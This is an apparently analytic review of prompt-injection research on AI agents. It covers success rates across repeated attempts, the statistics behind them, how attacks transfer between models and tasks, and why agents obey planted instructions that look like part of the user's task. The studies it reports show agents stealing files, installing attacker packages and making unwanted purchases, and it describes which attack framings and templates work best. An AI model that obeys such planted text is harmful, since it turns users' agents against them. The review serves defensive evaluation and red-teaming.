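In Conartist's tool-use results, the first attempt succeeded in 15.63 percent of cases. Of the remaining cases, the second attempt succeeded in 8.0 percent and the third in 12.5 percent. The drop would be expected once the easy cases are gone. The rise could mean that Conartist learned something from its first two failures, which the formula doesn't allow for either. MUZZLE's success rates also fall and then rise, at 7.5, 5.1 and 6.3 percent.

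Attackers sometimes learn enough as they go that their success rate doesn't fall. In the competition, successes against every model accumulated at a roughly constant pace, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Against several weaker models, the pace picked up after a few thousand attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues think somebody may have found an effective approach then and reused it. A single-attempt rate is therefore a poor predictor of what a persistent attacker will achieve. The only reliable way to find out is to run repeated attempts and report the success rate after different numbers of attempts, as Anthropic does.

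### Sampling error

A test with no successes still leaves room for a real weakness. To find how much, one can ask what true success rate would produce zero successes in 140 independent episodes just 5 percent of the time:

```
(1 − p)^140 = 0.05,  so  p = 1 − 0.05^(1/140) ≈ 2.1%
```

Saban's result is therefore compatible with any true rate up to about 2.1 percent. The paper gives 2.60 percent because it uses a two-sided interval, which is slightly more conservative. Either bound is low for a single attempt, but at 2.1 percent an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so the result doesn't rule out serious vulnerability to a persistent attacker. By the same calculation, Anthropic's zero successes in 129 browser scenarios give an upper bound of about 2.3 percent of scenarios.

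When a test does have some successes, researchers often use the Wilson interval, a range of true rates that are reasonably consistent with the result. For an observed rate *p* in *n* cases, with *z* = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, it is:

```
[ p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)
```

SIR succeeded in 12 of 50 cases against Opus 4.8, or 24 percent, with a confidence interval of about 14 to 37 percent. StepJack succeeded in 6 of the same 50 cases, or 12 percent, with an interval of about 6 to 24 percent. The overlap between these intervals doesn't settle whether SIR is better. Because Xiong and colleagues tested both attacks on the same cases, the proper comparison would look at the cases where only one attack succeeded.

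These intervals also assume that each run is an independent draw from the situations that matter, and few tests come close to that. SIR's 50 cases share two user errands. Saban's last 40 episodes, which imitate the best-known attacks, use just two tasks. Dziemian and colleagues report an average success rate of 3.13 percent for attacks on the competition's screen-operating agents, with an interval of 2.96 to 3.31 percent. The interval is narrow because there were tens of thousands of attempts, but they covered at most eight scenarios. A ninth could easily have a success rate well outside that range.

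The results for Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface may rest on even fewer scenarios. The attack success rates, 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them, match 11 and 8 successes out of 14. If Anthropic did use 14 scenarios, the Wilson intervals are about 52 to 92 percent without safeguards and 33 to 79 percent with them. The measured benefit of the safeguards would then be a difference of only three scenarios.

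## What carries over from one model to another

SIR, MUZZLE and Conartist all develop their attacks on a copy of the target agent. An attacker without one could develop an attack on a different model and hope that it still works on the target. Researchers say an attack transfers when it succeeds on a model, task or setting other than the one it was developed on. Defenders also need to know how well attacks transfer, because a company may test its agent on one model and later switch to another.

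### What the attacker reuses

Attackers can reuse anything from a finished text to a program that writes new ones.

| What carries over | What changes for the new target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An exact text | Nothing | Competition attacks replayed on other models |
| A template | A sentence or a few words, such as the attacker's goal | Groups of near-identical attacks in the competition |
| A general principle | All the wording, which a model writes afresh from advice in plain language | SIR's library |
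| A trained attack generator | All the wording, which the generator writes from what training stored in its weights | RL-Hammer |

An attack can be reused against a target that differs in the model, the user's task, or how much the attacker knows. An attack that works on a new model may still fail when the user gives a task the attacker didn't expect, so each kind of transfer needs its own test.

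### Replaying the competition's attacks

The largest test of whether exact attack texts transfer between models came after the Gray Swan competition. Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total. They reran each attack once on each of the 13 competing models and on two more, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 without its reasoning mode. The scenario and the conversation stayed the same, so the replays measure transfer across models but not across tasks. They left four models out of the scenarios with a screen because those models could not process images.

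| Target model | Replayed attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% |
| Kimi K2, without reasoning | 35% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |

These rates are much higher than those in the competition because every replayed attack had already worked at least once. They also include attacks developed on the target model, which matters most for Opus 4.5. Its 2.5 percent rate is about 67 successes out of 2,679 attacks. Forty-four of those attacks had originally beaten Opus 4.5, and at least half of the 44 worked on it again. The other 2,635 therefore succeeded against it at most about 1.7 percent of the time.

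How well an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it had first beaten.

| Attacks that had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% (repeat) | 44 to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1 to 5% | More than 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25 to 64% on more vulnerable models |

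The range of 44 to 81 percent is imprecise because there were only 44 attacks and each ran once per model. The Wilson interval is about 30 to 59 percent for the bottom of the range and 67 to 90 percent for the top, and it is wider for the models that skipped the screen scenarios. Even so, these attacks may have worked almost as reliably on other models as they did when repeated on Opus 4.5.

### Why attacks rarely transfer upwards

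Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack that overcomes strong safety training exploits a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, one that many models share. Attacks on vulnerable models can rely on simpler tricks that fail against better-trained models.

Part of the asymmetry needs no such explanation. Suppose people try the same pool of attacks on a strong model and a weak one. The share of attacks that beat both models is the same whichever model one starts from, so:

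```
P(beats weak | beats strong) × P(beats strong)
    = P(beats strong | beats weak) × P(beats weak)
```

Transfer between two models can look very lopsided even if both have the same kind of weakness and one simply has less of it. In the competition, 0.5 percent of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5 and 8.5 percent succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro. If 60 percent of the attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 also worked on Gemini, then only 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 8.5, or about 3.5 percent, of the attacks that succeeded against Gemini would work on Opus 4.5. Participants did not try the same attacks on every model, so this calculation only illustrates the effect.

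The arithmetic doesn't explain the high downward rates. If the two models' weaknesses were unrelated, attacks that beat Opus 4.5 would beat Gemini about as often as any other attempt does, which is 8.5 percent of the time. But the lowest rate for any model was 44 percent.

Shared weaknesses may explain the transfer rates, but so may the participants' behaviour. The competition hid the models' names but let people switch freely between models, so someone who found a text that worked on an easy model had good reason to try it on the others. If that text later beat Opus 4.5, it entered the set of 44 already known to work on another model. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that such reuse may inflate their transfer rates. A cleaner experiment would give attackers access to only one model and then replay their attacks on others.

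### Templates that work in many scenarios

Dziemian and colleagues looked for templates by converting each successful attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and linking attacks whose numbers were very similar. They kept only the groups that covered at least three scenarios, which left five. The largest contains 63 nearly identical attacks that present the situation to the agent as a simulation. Together, they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

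The 63 attacks cover at most a third of the 189 possible pairings of the 21 scenarios with the nine models, so they don't show that the template would work in every scenario on every model. The analysis also included only successes, so it gives no success rate for the template. One person wrote all 63 attacks, and each of three other groups also came from a single person. The wide coverage partly reflects how many scenarios a persistent participant tried.

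Dziemian and colleagues sorted all the attempts into 27 strategies and ranked them separately for tool-calling, coding and screen-operating agents. Only one strategy made the top three for more than one kind of agent. A template that works well on tool-calling agents may therefore be a poor guide to the risk for screen-operating agents.

### Principles learned on one model and used on another

SIR comes closer to the cleaner experiment because Xiong and colleagues could control which model it learned from. They took two principles, P9 and P10, that SIR had learned from failed attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them one at a time to the model that writes SIR's attacks. SIR then attacked Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash without further learning. These attacks used the same 50 cases, ten-attempt limit and joint-success measure as SIR's main test.

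| Target model | Original principles only | With P9 | With P10 | Learning on the target itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10% (5 cases) | 16% (8) | 14% (7) | 24% (12) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8% (4 cases) | 18% (9) | 12% (6) | 28% (14) |

SIR gained seven extra successes by learning directly on Opus 4.8 and ten by learning directly on Gemini. P9 produced three of the seven and five of the ten. Xiong and colleagues think P9 did better on Gemini because it exploits how agents come to trust a source, which may vary little between models. P10 depends more on how each model reacts to the phrasing of a request.

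All four changes are small increases. Xiong and colleagues describe this evidence as exploratory, and the exact McNemar test, which they use elsewhere in the paper, shows why. It considers only the cases where two methods had different outcomes. Even if P9 gained five cases against Gemini and lost none, chance would produce a split that uneven 6.25 percent of the time. The figure is at least 25 percent for a gain of three cases and at least 50 percent for a gain of two.

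### The same principles on a new task

Xiong and colleagues also tested transfer across tasks. SIR had learned its principles while agents were setting up a browser extension or creating a terminal shortcut. The researchers froze its whole library and gave it one attempt at each of 50 new cases in which the user wanted to install a software package.

| Target model | Original principles only | With the learned library |
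|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28% (14 of 50) | 48% (24 of 50) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12% (6 of 50) | 20% (10 of 50) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6% (3 of 50) | 26% (13 of 50) |

The Gemini result is the strongest statistically. The original principles succeeded in only three cases, so the learned library could have failed in at most three cases where they worked. Even with three such losses, the McNemar test would give a p-value of about 0.02. The result for Opus 4.6 would also be significant at the usual 5 percent level if the library had no more than five such losses, but the paper does not give that number. The gain of four cases against Opus 4.8 could easily be due to chance.

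With the library, SIR came within two to six percentage points of its success rates on the original cases, where it had ten attempts and could learn as it went. But the new task may be easier to attack. Without the library, SIR succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 12 percent of the new cases on a single attempt, compared with 10 percent of the original cases within ten attempts.

The new task also resembles the old ones, since all three involve following technical instructions in a forum and the planted text is always a comment in the thread. Xiong and colleagues say the experiment does not show that the principles would work in other applications or through other injection surfaces. The principles stayed fixed, but SIR wrote new text for each comment after being told the user's new request.

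*Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (Hou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea, SAVOR, on agents that call tools. SAVOR analyzes successful and failed attacks in advance and condenses them into written strategies. It then attacks each new case once, without feedback. The paper tests it on two benchmarks, one with attacker tools not used in training and the other with new attacker goals.

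SAVOR's learned strategies raised the attack success rate by 23.1 percentage points in the test with new tools and by 28.6 points in the test with new goals. The new goals were partly familiar, since two of the three tools in that test had also appeared in training. A library that SAVOR learned against one defence also helped against another, although both defences only changed the agent's prompt. Like SIR, SAVOR is given the user's request when it writes the attack. These results suggest that general advice can help in cases beyond those it came from, as long as the attacker can still fit the text to the task.

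### Attacks developed on small open models

Anyone can download an open model and attack it as often as they like without the developer noticing. Attackers might perfect an injection this way and then use it on a commercial agent. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested this with AgentDojo, a set of simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat tasks for agents that call tools.

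The study compared two automated methods. GCG, a gradient-based method, surrounds the attacker's request with extra tokens and replaces them one at a time. It uses the model's weights to estimate which replacement would most increase the probability of a compliant reply, and the result is mostly gibberish. TAP, a tree-search method, produces readable text and needs only the ability to query the target. One language model writes several candidate injections, another scores the target's responses, and the search continues from the best candidates.

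The researchers developed GCG texts on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and replayed them unchanged on seven other models. They used 20 combinations of user task and attacker goal and included only texts that had worked on Qwen3-4B at least once. They tested texts written for a single task and texts meant to work on many.

| Target model | Text for one task | Text for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
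| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% each | Under 2% each |

The texts kept much of their effect on a Qwen model almost 60 times as large but lost nearly all of it on models from other companies. Hofer and colleagues conclude that differences in design and training are a bigger barrier to transfer than differences in size. But they developed the texts on only one model, and they say that using several at once might help a text transfer.

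They also replayed only the GCG texts, so the experiment shows that gibberish fitted to one small model seldom works elsewhere but does not test how well TAP's readable texts would transfer. Some indirect evidence suggests that these would also transfer poorly. When Hofer and colleagues ran TAP directly on each model, it succeeded in about 45 percent of runs against Qwen3-4B and under 5 percent against GPT-5. Texts that claimed authority to override the user's task often worked on Qwen3-4B but mostly failed on GPT-5. The few that worked on GPT-5 made the extra action look like part of the user's task. GPT-5 also tended to ask the user for more details before acting, which stopped many attacks.

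TAP can also produce a reusable template that wraps around any attacker goal. The researchers developed such templates on email, banking and chat tasks, then tested them on travel tasks. The templates lost little of their effect against Qwen3-4B but never worked on the travel tasks against GPT-5. Writing good templates also required a capable attacker model. Templates targeting GPT-5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time when GPT-5 wrote them and 0.4 percent when GPT-5-mini did.

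Access to the model's weights was less useful than one might expect. In a smaller test on Qwen3-4B, a version of GCG that chose replacements at random did about as well as the version guided by gradients, which require the weights. Their success rates were roughly 33 and 25 percent, respectively.

The competition gives better support for a barrier between weak and strong models than for one between open and closed models. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that beat the open model Qwen3 VL but did not transfer to any closed model, and Hofer and colleagues cite them in support of their own result. The organisers selected these attacks for release on that basis, so they don't provide a transfer rate. The full set of Qwen attacks worked 25 to 64 percent of the time on the more vulnerable models, a group that appears to include closed ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

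### Trained attack generators

*Learning to Inject* (2026) is one of the few papers to directly compare replaying finished texts with using a trained generator, again on AgentDojo's tool-calling agents. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) developed AutoInject, which uses reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write a short addition to a plainly stated malicious request. Most attempts fail, which gives the model little to learn from, so a second model also judges whether each new text is more promising than the best one so far.

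Chen and colleagues' transfer tests used texts that AutoInject had written against GPT-5-nano for five banking tasks. RL-Hammer, the rival method, trained a generator on 114 banking tasks against the same model. One test kept the attacker's goal the same across 16 banking tasks. The other used eight combinations of user task and attacker goal from all four parts of AgentDojo.

| Target model | AutoInject, same goal | RL-Hammer, same goal | AutoInject, mixed tasks | RL-Hammer, mixed tasks |
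|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 22.9% | 48.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 7.9% | 4.2% | 20.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5% | 2.1% | 15.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 0.0% | 55.8% | 0.0% |

AutoInject's texts can evidently work on other companies' models, but their success rates vary widely. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate was 1.7 percent in one test and 55.8 percent in the other, so the choice of tasks can matter as much as the choice of model. In the test with the higher rate, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed the user's task in only 6.7 percent of runs, compared with 50 percent without an attack. The injection and the user's task therefore cannot have both succeeded in more than 6.7 percent of runs, and most users would have noticed that something had gone wrong.

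RL-Hammer's generator carried over poorly to new kinds of task, even on the model it had trained against. Of the eight mixed combinations on GPT-5-nano, it succeeded only in the two banking ones. It seems to have learned much more about attacking banking tasks than about attacking agents in general. All the targets in these tests are small or old models, so the results provide little evidence about current frontier agents.

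### From practice to a stranger's computer

In nearly all these experiments, the attacker knew the user's request when writing or choosing the text, but a real attacker would usually have to guess it.

Rong and colleagues tested Conartist on tool-use tasks it had not practised on. Its success rate was 17 to 32 percent when it could practise on the same task, but fell to 3.65 percent when the user's task changed after practice and to 2.78 percent when the task was unknown. The two lower rates match 21 and 16 successes in 576 cases, the size of the main tool-use test.

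This drop is much larger than SIR's on its new task, but SIR wrote new text for the new request, which gave it a closer fit than Conartist had. Conartist's false premises also have to fit the user's task, which is hard when the attacker cannot predict that task. On an installation thread, where the task is easy to guess, an attacker may face conditions closer to SIR's.

### Attacking without access, and testing on one model

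An attacker who can't experiment on a particular company's agent can often pay to use the same underlying model, but lacks the company's harness, its safeguards and the user's request. The evidence suggests that not having these matters at least as much as not knowing which model the agent uses. Keeping the model's name secret would therefore give a company little protection, especially since attacks that beat the most robust model in the competition worked on every other model at least 44 percent of the time.

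Small open models appear to be poor stand-ins for strong commercial ones, at least among the 2024 and 2025 models tested. Hofer and colleagues leave open whether the gap will persist as open models approach the frontier.

Because of this asymmetry, testing with old attacks can badly mislead a defender. None of the sampled attacks that beat Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, so a company that replayed only those would have seen a perfect score. Yet participants who attacked Opus 4.5 directly sometimes beat it. Testing a strong model requires attacks developed against that model or one at least as robust.

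A company that switches models should repeat its tests. On Gemini 3 Pro, 16 percent of the replayed attacks worked, compared with 45 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but an upgrade can also make an agent easier to attack, as with Opus 4.8. If a product sometimes hands work to a cheaper model, that model needs its own test, because an attack found on the stronger model is quite likely to work on the weaker one.

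## Why models carry out low-harm injections

When Hofer and colleagues attacked GPT-5 with readable text, the few attacks that worked made the extra action look like part of the user's task. An attacker can also use a low-harm injection, which asks for something so minor that nobody has much reason to object, such as starring a repository (clicking a button to show public approval of a software project). Current models attempt many such actions, for at least two possible reasons: the action may seem too harmless to refuse, or it may seem to be part of the user's task. If low harm is the main reason, attacks that ask for more harmful actions should usually fail, but if fit with the task is the main reason, harmful actions that fit the task can succeed too.

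### Three meanings of "invisible"

Writers on prompt injection use "invisible" for three things. Planted text may be hidden from people, for example by a style rule that makes it transparent. It may be in plain view but somewhere people rarely read, such as a footer or the end of a long thread. Or the text may be easy to see, but the action it leads to looks like normal work.

*Invisible Ink Threats*, published in August 2026, is about actions that look like normal work. Its planted posts open with an emphatic claim to be important. The posts are visible, so a filter that strips hidden text from web pages would leave them in place.

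### Why a severity check misses small actions

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many agents pause before a payment or a deletion. Both protections depend on how harmful an action looks. Starring a repository looks too harmless to trigger either one at any practical threshold, even if the user didn't want it.

Severity and fit with the task are separate properties, and an attack can combine them in four ways:

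| | Seems to belong to the user's task | Seems unrelated to it |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Installing an extra package from an official source | Starring a stranger's repository |
| Serious | Installing a package from an attacker's server | Deleting a system file |

A severity check can stop only the actions in the bottom row. It may also miss the attacker's package, because the command to install it looks much like any other installation command.

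Filters that look for suspicious wording have a related problem: whether an agent should do what an email asks depends on what the user delegated to it, and the email doesn't contain that information. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a test with pairs of professional emails that shared a body and differed in one clause. Some emails claimed an authorisation that the user had never given. Prompt Guard 2, a classifier trained to detect injections, could barely tell the two versions apart, scoring 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation.

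A single star does little for a software project, but an attacker can collect one from every agent that reads the same post. If 1,000 agents read it and 300 comply, the project gains 300 stars from genuine accounts, which may lead people who choose software by its popularity to install it. The users whose agents gave the stars lose almost nothing, so they have little reason to complain. Other small actions prepare for larger ones. Installing a harmless package, for example, could lead to harm later if the attacker controls the package and adds malicious code in an update.

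*Invisible Ink Threats* argues that low-harm injections are more realistic than destructive ones, since deleting a stranger's files gains the attacker nothing. That is reasonable for attackers who want money or reputation, and it fits the promotional instructions that Microsoft found on company websites. But some people do plant deletion commands, which Google and Sewani both found on live pages.

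### How II-Bench works

The study's benchmark, II-Bench, has 444 cases on copies of the three services that RedTeamCUA uses: 156 on the Reddit-style forum and 144 each on ownCloud and Rocket.Chat. In each case, the user wants help with an ordinary task, typically installing software by following instructions that people have written on the service. The planted text presents an extra action as a requirement of the task and then gives a correct command, so the user still gets a working program.

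The extra actions fall into three categories:

| Category | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Posts and navigation | 48 | Opening an outside page, starring a repository, subscribing to a post |
| Sending files | 180 | Reading a local file and posting its contents in a reply |
| Downloads | 216 | Installing an irrelevant package from an official source, or one from the attacker's server |

Severity rises within each category. The files range from ordinary documents, to ones that hold passwords and personal contacts, to system files that control who can log in to the machine. Some download cases repeat the download several times to see whether the agent notices. "Low-harm" describes only part of the benchmark, because leaking a password or running an attacker's code is a serious compromise even when the command looks ordinary.

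The researchers also varied how specific the user's request was and whether the planted instruction was in prose or code. A loose request states only the user's goal, while a specific one also sets out the procedure to follow. The code versions give the instruction as commands the agent could run, but the posts and navigation cases come only in prose.

Seven models attempted the cases in a decoupled evaluation, with a limit of ten steps per case and no user to consult. An attack counted as successful if the agent showed an intention to carry it out, whether or not it finished. The results are therefore rates of attempted attacks, and completed attacks would probably be rarer.

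### Results by model, request and platform

| Model | Loose request | Specific request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.8% | 36.9% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 57.7% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 64.4% | 45.9% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 65.3% | 41.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 82.0% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90.5% | 73.9% |

Each figure covers 222 cases. Claude's published average of 45.5 percent under specific requests is uncertain, because the nine detailed results behind it average 37.8 percent. Five of those nine are identical to GPT-5.1's, which suggests a copying error in the detailed results. The published average is probably right, because it agrees with Claude's results in another table.

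Specific user requests lowered the rate for every model, by 15 to 30 percentage points. The researchers suggest that when a request is loose, the agent has to work out the procedure from the page, where the attacker can add a step. When the user spells out the procedure, an extra step departs from the user's instructions. Liao and colleagues also found that attacks worked less well when the user's request was detailed.

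Specific requests protected agents less in chat than on the forum. They cut the attack rate from 56 percent to about 30 on the forum, but only from 76 to 63 percent in chat. GPT-5 mini tried to send the file in all 60 chat cases that asked for one, half of which had specific requests. Two other models tried more often when the request was specific.

Across both kinds of request, the attack rate was 43.2 percent on the forum, 66.3 percent on ownCloud and 69.5 percent in chat. The researchers attribute the forum's lower rate to clutter, since the planted post appears among many other threads and comments. They also think agents trust someone who talks to them. In the chat cases, a language model plays a helpful expert and delivers the injection in conversation. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't test either one separately. Because the chat attacker actively converses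 with the agent, the chat results are also weaker evidence about ordinary planted text.

### Commands and prose

The researchers report that commands worked better than prose against every model. They suggest that an agent following an installation guide expects to run code and may copy a command without examining it. The average advantage is 8.1 percentage points in their text but 10.4 in the table beside it.

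About half of that advantage comes from the mix of cases. All the posts and navigation cases, the category with the lowest success rate, are prose cases. Removing them gives a fairer comparison, shown here to the nearest percentage point.

| Model | Prose, all cases | Prose, without posts and navigation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% | 43% | 52% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 43% | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47% | 54% | 66% |
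| MiniMax-M3 | 49% | 53% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 63% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 67% | 74% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Average | 55% | 60% | 65% |

The average advantage of code is then about five points. It disappears for Claude, Qwen and Gemini, the three models that attempted the most attacks overall. Code therefore isn't the universal amplifier the researchers describe, though it may still make attacks more effective against the other four models.

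### Low harm or a good fit?

The mildest injections, which asked for posts or navigation, succeeded least often. Models attempted 31.2 percent of them, compared with 61.2 percent of the file thefts and 63.2 percent of the downloads. The mildest category came last on each platform and for each of the seven models, which suggests that low harm was not why models carried out these injections.

The lack of code versions doesn't explain this, because the prose versions of the other two categories succeeded about 60 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that installing a package blends in with a job that already consists of installing packages, while starring a repository has no obvious connection with it. They also suggest that weaker models can't manage the several clicks that a post requires, since these attacks succeeded more often against the stronger models (75 percent of the time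 against Gemini 3.5 Flash and 35.4 percent against Claude Sonnet 4.6).

Lack of skill is the less convincing explanation. The benchmark measures intention, so failed attempts also count. Stealing a file also requires the agent to read the file and then post its contents, yet GPT-5 mini attempted 61 percent of those thefts and only 17 percent of the posting and navigation tasks.

Fit with the task explains the downloads well but the thefts less well, because publishing a local file does no more to install a program than starring a repository does. Perhaps agents are more likely to treat a request for a file as part of setup than a request for a star. The chat cases may have a simpler explanation, since people often send files in chat.

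The SIR experiments also give little sign that milder goals succeed more often. Across the three models Xiong and colleagues attacked, SIR got the agent to stop a system service in 10 of 12 cases, but to create an unwanted file in only 2 of 6. These samples are far too small to rank the goals, but the results count against the idea that injections succeed because they are harmless.

### Moving the attacker's goal away from the user's

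A better test would keep the harm about the same and change only how closely the attacker's goal resembles the user's. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this with StakeBench, a benchmark set in a working test shop. Its attackers can write product reviews with ratings and edit sellers' product details, but they can't add pop-ups or change the page's structure.

StakeBench ran each of its 264 cases three times on four agents, for 3,168 runs in total. Each agent paired one of two browser programs, Browser Use or NanoBrowser, with one of two 2025 models, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Indirect injection was used in 1,872 of the runs. The rest put the attack directly into the user's request, for comparison. GPT-5 also judged whether each attack had succeeded, and it agreed with human reviewers 90.7 percent of the time. Indirect attacks succeeded in 41.7 to 68.6 percent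 of runs, depending on the agent.

To test distance, the researchers took one attack that induces a purchase and varied the request in the planted review. Each rate below is based on 72 runs.

| What the review asks for | Browser Use | NanoBrowser |
|---|---|---|
| A product from the category the user wanted | 70.8% | 79.2% |
| A product from another category | 30.6% | 27.8% |
| Something other than a purchase | 5.6% | 27.8% |

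The first two rows are the most informative because the action is the same in both. The agent has to buy something the user didn't choose, using the same checkout, so a rule that only checked for purchases would treat both cases alike. Yet the attack's success rate fell by more than half when the product came from another category. The harm differs slightly, since a different brand of shampoo is less of a loss than a video game the user never wanted.

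The third row is harder to interpret because the action changed too. The attack success rate against NanoBrowser stayed at 27.8 percent, but the agent failed to do the user's task properly in 48.6 percent of runs, compared with 8.3 percent when the product was similar. An injection that fits the task poorly may therefore disrupt the agent even when the attack fails, while one that fits well is more likely to leave the user with a completed order and no sign of trouble.

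Some successful attacks involving similar products may not show poor judgment by the agent. In at least one of StakeBench's purchase attacks, the user tells the agent to buy a different item if the reviews recommend one. An agent that does so has followed the user's instructions and trusted a dishonest review, as a human shopper might. Wang and colleagues count this as a successful attack because the attacker chose the product. No rule about ignoring commands in web pages would have prevented it without also making the agent disobey the user.

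The researchers also measured how the user's wording affected the success rate. With the full request, an attack of this kind succeeded 77.8 percent of the time. The rate fell to 66.0 percent without permission to complete purchases using the account's saved details, and to 61.1 percent without urgency. They conclude that the more discretion a user grants, the easier it is for an attacker's goal to fall within it. The gap between loose and specific requests in II-Bench also suggests this.

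In StakeBench's other attacks, severity and fit do not always go together. For each attack, the table gives the average success rate over the four agents, and the lowest and highest rates for any single version of the attack on any one agent.

| Aim of the planted review | Runs | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distort the agent's assessment of a product | 144 | 92% | 75–100% |
| Make the agent cancel the purchase | 288 | 79% | 56–97% |
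| Make it buy the attacker's product | 288 | 77% | 53–100% |
| Change the delivery address | 288 | 56% | 0–89% |
| Keep it moving between product pages | 144 | 56% | 44–61% |
| Make it post a damaging review | 144 | 41% | 6–61% |
| Make it place several orders | 288 | 29% | 0–75% |
| Make it publish the user's personal details | 144 | 18% | 0–44% |
| Make it publish order or payment details | 144 | 17% | 0–53% |

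The aims at the top are close to what a shopping agent does anyway, and those at the bottom are both harmful and out of place. Changing the delivery address is an exception because it is harmful but fits the agent's normal work at the checkout. The user pays and the goods go to a stranger, which is at least as bad as receiving duplicates, yet injections that changed the address succeeded almost twice as often as those that ordered duplicates.

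The damaging reviews are an exception in the other direction. The user had asked the agent to write a review based on other people's comments, so the attack fitted the task closely, yet it succeeded in only 41 percent of runs. Wording and software also matter. With GPT-5 in Browser Use, one version of the address attack succeeded in 2.8 percent of runs and the other in 88.9 percent.

An attack may also need to be consistent with the content around it. The researchers paired a hostile review, meant to make the agent cancel a purchase, with either a matching low rating or a contradictory high one. The high rating cut the attack's success rate from 55.6 to 19.4 percent with GPT-5 but made no difference with Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5's sensitivity to the mismatch offers little protection in practice because whoever writes the review also chooses the rating.

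Attackers can often make an injection fit the user's task better by guessing what visitors to the page want. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports that light tailoring to the user's task made attacks 5.6 times as successful on one test site and 2.5 times as successful on another. An attack counted as successful if the agent made a single click, so these results don't show whether the agent would have kept following the injection.

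An injection can succeed without fitting the user's task, however. *No More, No Less* (2026) finds that agents working in a terminal also carry out instructions unrelated to the user's task, even in runs where they complete the task. Some injections may succeed simply because the agent follows whatever instructions it encounters while working. In that case, a good fit would raise the chance of success but only partly explain why injections work.

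### Gemini 3.5 Flash at 0 percent and at 90 percent

Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most vulnerable model in II-Bench, with an attack success rate of 90.5 percent under loose requests. When Xiong and colleagues tried RedTeamCUA's fixed template on it, the attack failed in all 50 cases, so its true success rate is probably below about 7 percent. This gap fits II-Bench's argument that models intercept strong attacks and let mild ones pass. RedTeamCUA's goals include deleting files and weakening permissions, while II-Bench's are mostly less destructive. But the tests also differ in several other ways.

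The biggest difference may be the scoring. II-Bench counts an intention to act, while Xiong and colleagues required joint success. In the original RedTeamCUA tests, agents attempted many data thefts on the forum but completed none, so the choice of scoring alone can turn a high rate into zero. The template also failed in all 14 deletion cases, which scoring explains less well because a deletion often takes a single command.

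Placement also differs. II-Bench starts the agent at the planted content and spreads its cases over three platforms, while all 50 of Xiong and colleagues' cases use a forum comment. The starting point can affect the success rate considerably. In StakeBench, a purchase attack on Browser Use succeeded 97.2 percent of the time when the agent started at the planted review and 70.8 percent when it started at the shop's home page. But platform explains little of the gap for Gemini, whose rate on II-Bench's forum alone was still 82 percent.

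The attacker's goal cannot be the whole explanation either. Both tests include stealing data through a forum. Gemini attempted this in 50 of 60 cases in II-Bench, while the fixed template failed in all ten of Xiong and colleagues' cases. II-Bench's files have three levels of sensitivity, and only one of these is harmless. Much of the difference must therefore come from scoring, the injection's placement, the user's task or the software around the model.

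Urgent wording is not enough to make Gemini refuse in every setting. II-Bench's planted text also opens by stressing that it is important, and Gemini usually followed it. This casts doubt on one explanation for the zero result. Xiong and colleagues think newer models recognise the template's urgent, commanding language and reject it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows a similar split. It resisted Saban's multi-step browser attacks but not the best attack through a skill file. An agent has a reason to follow what it reads in a skill file, as it does in II-Bench's installation threads. Having that reason may explain more of the difference than the severity of the attacks does.

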